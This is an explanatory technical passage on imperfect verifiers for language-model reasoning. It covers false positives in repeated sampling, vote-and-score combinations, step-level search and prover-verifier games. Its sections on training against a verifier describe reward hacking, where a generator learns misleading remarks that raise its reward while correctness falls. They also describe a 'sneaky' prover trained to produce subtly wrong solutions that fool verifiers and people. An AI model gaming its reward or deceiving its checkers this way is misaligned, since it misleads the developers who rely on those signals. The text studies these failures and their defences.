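A verifier that was right 70% of the time did far worse than a majority vote. With one that was right 90% of the time, the measured result was 53%, while the formula from the first section would give about 70% if every problem were equally hard. Hard problems explain the difference, because when only one of 32 answers is correct, this verifier accepts about three wrong answers for each correct one.

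The same effect makes a late success suspicious. If the verifier rejects 50 solutions and accepts the 51st, the problem is probably hard for the generator, and the acceptance is more likely to be a mistake. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) checked this by grouping mathematics problems by how many attempts it took to find an accepted solution, then having human experts re-examine a random sample. Accepted solutions were wrong more often when they had taken more attempts to find. Language-model judges given the same task underestimated how often the verifier had erred.

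If wrong answers do harm, stopping early can therefore be better even when computation is free. Suppose the generator solves half the problems with probability 50% per attempt and the other, harder half with probability 1%. The verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. About 95% of accepted solutions are correct on the easy problems, but only 15% are on the hard ones. After a few attempts, the system has answered most of the easy problems, and most of the solutions it accepts after that are wrong. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit is five attempts per problem.

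Stroebl and colleagues found limits of this size in practice. They drew 200 programs per problem from several models, including the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, and varied the penalty for a wrong program from zero to eight times the value of a correct one. The best number of attempts was often below ten. For weak models and high penalties it was zero, so the operator would do better not to use the model.

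Small searches are much safer. Iyengar proves that an imperfect verifier lowers the chance of success by at most its false positive rate times the number of samples, compared with a verifier that accepts correct solutions at the same rate and never accepts wrong ones. With a false positive rate of 1%, the loss is at most five percentage points for five samples. For 100 samples, the bound reaches 100 points and guarantees nothing.

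### Combining scores with votes

Majority voting fails when the generator makes the same mistake repeatedly, while best-of-N selection with a verifier can fail because a single solution gets an undeserved high score. Montgomery and colleagues combined the two methods, using their 1.5-billion-parameter discriminative verifier and a 32-billion-parameter generator.

The simplest combination is a weighted vote, which adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. A second method takes the average score for each answer and subtracts a penalty if few solutions support it:

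$$\text{value}(a) = \bar r_a - \alpha\,\frac{\ln N}{n_a + 1}$$

Here $\bar r_a$ is the average score of the solutions that reach answer $a$, $n_a$ is the number of those solutions, and $\alpha$, which the researchers set to 0.5, controls the size of the penalty. With 32 solutions, an answer that appears once loses 0.87 and one that appears ten times loses 0.16. To win, the answer that appears once needs an average score 0.71 higher, which is most of the range if scores run from 0 to 1.

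| Way of choosing among 32 solutions | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no choice | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Majority vote | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Best-of-32 | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Weighted vote | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Average score with penalty | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

Best-of-32 trailed the majority vote on all three mathematics benchmarks, but the same scores improved the vote by 0.5 to 2.5 points when the two were combined. Each AIME competition has only 30 problems, so even the largest difference is less than one problem. But the pattern is the same on all four benchmarks, and the scoring takes little computation.

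With limited computation, the combined methods also beat the 32-billion-parameter generative verifier from the first section's compute comparison. With enough computation to write about eight solutions to an AIME 2025 problem, the small scorer with votes was 6.1 points more accurate. With enough for 16, it was 2.5 points more accurate. Beyond about 35, the generative verifier was more accurate, because further samples had stopped improving accuracy much.

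### Searching one step at a time

A verifier that judges steps can also guide the generator while it is still writing a solution. In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of a generator that writes random zeros and ones when the only acceptable output is a string of zeros. For a string of 20, writing whole strings until one is right takes an average of about 21 million symbols. Checking each symbol as it appears reduces the average to 40. Their proof assumes that the verifier never errs, and they note that a real one is likely to be less accurate on unfamiliar partial solutions.

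Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an imperfect verifier in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*. Their main generator had 1.5 billion parameters, and they used the 7-billion-parameter process verifier from Zhang, Zheng and colleagues. Because the verifier was larger than the generator, the results are about how to use an imperfect verifier, not how small one can be.

They tested beam search, which keeps several partial solutions, generates several next steps for each, and continues with the highest-scoring ones. They compared it with a method that accepts a proposed step with a probability that rises with its score, trying up to five proposals per step. This method writes five complete solutions independently, and a majority vote then picks the answer.

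| Method | Competition mathematics | Science questions | Logic puzzles | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 70.6% | 56.0% | 44.2% | 47.9% |
| Majority vote of 25 | 76.5% | 63.4% | 56.0% | 56.2% |
| Weighted vote of 25 | 80.5% | 67.0% | 56.2% | 59.4% |
| Beam search on step scores | 77.4% | 44.8% | 38.0% | 46.0% |
| Beam search, then majority vote | 78.4% | 62.1% | 56.6% | 57.0% |
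| Random acceptance, then majority vote | 81.1% | 70.3% | 64.5% | 63.1% |

Beam search helped on competition mathematics, the subject of the verifier's training data. On science questions and logic puzzles, it did worse than a single attempt with no verifier, although it generated over 30 times as many tokens on average. Enlarging the search also reduced accuracy outside the training subject. On science questions, the decline began once the search kept about three partial solutions with three proposals for each.

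Fadeeva and colleagues found that the generator sometimes restated the problem or listed its conditions again, and that these steps, though correct, could get high scores without advancing the solution. A search that maximises step scores will favour such steps, so the researchers trained a second model to predict whether a partial solution would lead to the right answer. The random method used both scores, which accounts for part of its lead, but it still averaged 61.8% with the step score alone.

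By the paper's estimate, the random method also needed 6.5 times as much computation as the majority vote of 25, because the 7-billion-parameter verifier had to process every proposed step.

### Training the generator against the verifier

Sampling doesn't change the generator, so a mistake it makes once in a million attempts will rarely appear among 100 solutions. Training with the verifier's verdict as the reward can make the same mistake common, because it makes accepted solutions more likely whether or not they are correct.

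In the earlier example, the verifier accepted 54 correct solutions from the new generator for every 20 wrong ones. If training raised the probability of all these accepted solutions by the same factor, the generator would end up writing only accepted solutions, and 73% of them would be correct, the same limit as for repeated sampling.

In practice, the outcome could be much worse, because some mistakes are easier to learn than correct solutions, and one misleading habit may work on every problem. A generator could learn, for example, to make false remarks like those that misled code verifiers in Aletheia. The acceptance rate would then approach 100% while the share of correct solutions fell, and a developer who watched only the reward would see steady improvement.

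Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking. It can happen with any learned reward, because the reward only approximates what the developer wants, and training pushes the generator towards cases where the approximation is wrong. Developers usually limit it by penalising the generator for moving far from its original behaviour and by checking some of its solutions against known answers. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained against a verifier may exploit its weaknesses, although their experiments covered only sampling.

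### Prover-verifier games

A developer can also train the verifier on solutions written to mislead it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this in the OpenAI experiment mentioned in the first section, which used a strong and a weak GPT-4 model. They trained in rounds on grade-school mathematics problems, and they call the generator the prover.

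1. The researchers train the verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using solutions from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. They train the prover by reinforcement learning in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data, and the next round begins.

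In the formal version of the game, a helpful prover always gets a higher reward for a correct solution than for a wrong one, however convincing the wrong one is. The verifier's score matters only when comparing correct solutions. This rule removes the incentive to mislead, but applying it requires an answer key.

The aim was to make solutions easier for people to check, with the small verifier standing in for a person. A prover trained only for correctness was the most accurate, but people with limited time found its solutions hard to judge. The helpful prover's solutions stayed easy to check. It was more accurate than the starting model but less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

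Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to mislead and the helpful prover became more accurate. People became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's, because the method also trained the sneaky prover to make subtler errors.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that a perfectly reliable verifier corresponds to a stable outcome of the game, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy. The proof allows the prover to be any function, but real networks are more limited, and training is not guaranteed to reach such an outcome. The verifier's measured robustness covers only the attacks the researchers tried.

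*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the legibility tax by splitting the prover's job between two models. It leaves the solver unchanged and trains a second model, a translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions in a form that a verifier can check. The paper reports that the solutions were easier to follow and no less accurate, but it leaves a study with human readers to future work. It also suggests another cause for the original tax, namely that the prover had no room to reason before writing its solution.

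### A guarantee for a verifier that keeps learning

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, prove a guarantee for a more limited setting. Their verifier classifies each step of a solution, in order, as right or wrong. During training, an expert then reveals the true answer and the verifier updates. The guarantee limits the total number of mistakes the verifier can make on any sequence of steps, including one designed to mislead it, so the training data need not resemble what comes later.

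This assumes that each step can be judged from the problem and the earlier steps, and that one of the candidate verifiers makes that judgement perfectly. The learner can then follow the candidates' majority vote and discard every candidate that the expert contradicts. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining candidates, so a learner that starts with 1,024 makes at most ten mistakes.

Never accepting a wrong step can be far harder. The learner then has to reject a step whenever any remaining candidate would, and each mistake may remove only one candidate. In the worst case, it wrongly rejects 1,023 correct steps. In the example Balcan and colleagues use to prove this, each candidate rejects a different solution and accepts all others. If one wrong acceptance is allowed, the learner can accept everything until it wrongly accepts the one bad solution, which is its only mistake.

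The learned verifier can greatly improve a weak generator. Suppose a generator has a 50% chance of getting each of a solution's 20 steps right. Alone, it writes a correct solution about once in a million attempts. With the verifier, it proposes one step at a time and tries again after each rejection. If the verifier accepts nothing after a set number of tries, the system answers "I don't know".

With high probability, training produces a system with these limits:

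$$P(\text{wrong solution}) \le \epsilon_s, \qquad P(\text{"I don't know"}) \le (1-\gamma) + \epsilon_c + \epsilon_s + \delta$$

Here γ is the share of problems on which the generator has a reasonable chance of getting each next step right, and δ is a small allowance for bad luck. The other two terms limit how often the verifier accepts a wrong step (ε_s) or rejects a correct one (ε_c). A developer chooses their sum, which is split in proportion to how many mistakes of each kind the learner is allowed. If the sum is 10%, the learner is allowed 99 wrong rejections and one wrong acceptance, γ is 90% and δ is 1%, then the system gives a wrong solution to at most 0.1% of problems and says "I don't know" on at most 21%.

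However, training could require a huge number of expert judgements. For 20-step solutions with a 50% chance per step, the paper's formula gives a worst-case limit of about 140 million, up to an unspecified constant factor. Real training might need far fewer. If each problem has only a few correct solutions, a list of them can replace the expert.

The generator may adapt to the verifier only within a single problem. After a rejection, it can propose something different, but it starts afresh on the next problem. The guarantee therefore covers search and feedback, but not a generator that learns during training to exploit the verifier.

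The guarantee also fails if nobody can judge a step from the problem and the earlier steps. In the customer-name sorting example, the evidence of the bug was in another file. No candidate that sees only the function can always be right, so the learner may eventually discard every candidate, and the limit on its mistakes no longer holds. A step can also be valid but lead nowhere, like the restatements that misled beam search. To guarantee complete solutions, the expert's labels must also reflect whether a step makes progress.

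### Retraining, extra verifiers and abstaining

Retraining the verifier on fresh solutions has the best support. Kirchner and colleagues' verifier became more robust over successive rounds, and Balcan and colleagues prove that older data can be a poor substitute. They construct a generator that behaves normally until the verifier rejects a correct step. After that, it often proposes one particular wrong step. A perfect verifier never triggers this behaviour, so records of the generator working with a perfect verifier contain no examples of it. A verifier trained only on those records must either reject a large share of correct steps or accept wrong ones far more often than a verifier trained on the consequences of its own mistakes. But every round of retraining needs new labels, which are hardest to get where a verifier would be most useful.

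Adding a second verifier helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a generator is correct 60% of the time, and the system accepts only solutions that pass two verifiers, each with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.5. If the verifiers err independently, the share of accepted solutions that are correct rises from 73% with one verifier to 83% with both. If they make the same mistakes, it stays at 73%. Fadeeva and colleagues combined two scores from models with the same origin but different training targets. With random acceptance, using both scores was 0.7 to 4.4 points better than using either alone. In beam search, the combination averaged 53.6%, compared with 46.0% for the step score alone and 58.7% for the prediction of success alone. Adding an unreliable signal can therefore make a search worse. Neither this experiment nor Weaver's combination of 33 verifiers trained a generator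 against the verifiers. Such training could push the generator toward misleading solutions that all the verifiers accept, even if their errors were independent at first, because those solutions would earn the highest reward.

Abstaining limits the harm when the system has no good solution to offer. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should answer only when the chance of being correct is above c/(1 + c). The new generator's accepted solutions are correct 73% of the time, so they are worth using only if c is below about 2.7. A long search makes abstaining less likely. On a problem that the generator can't solve, a verifier with a false positive rate of 5% rejects all of ten attempts 60% of the time, but all of 100 attempts less than 1% of the time. The system in *Verify to Amplify* avoids this by limiting the number of tries at each step and keeping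 wrong acceptances rare. The evidence that this works is mathematical and holds only under the paper's assumptions.
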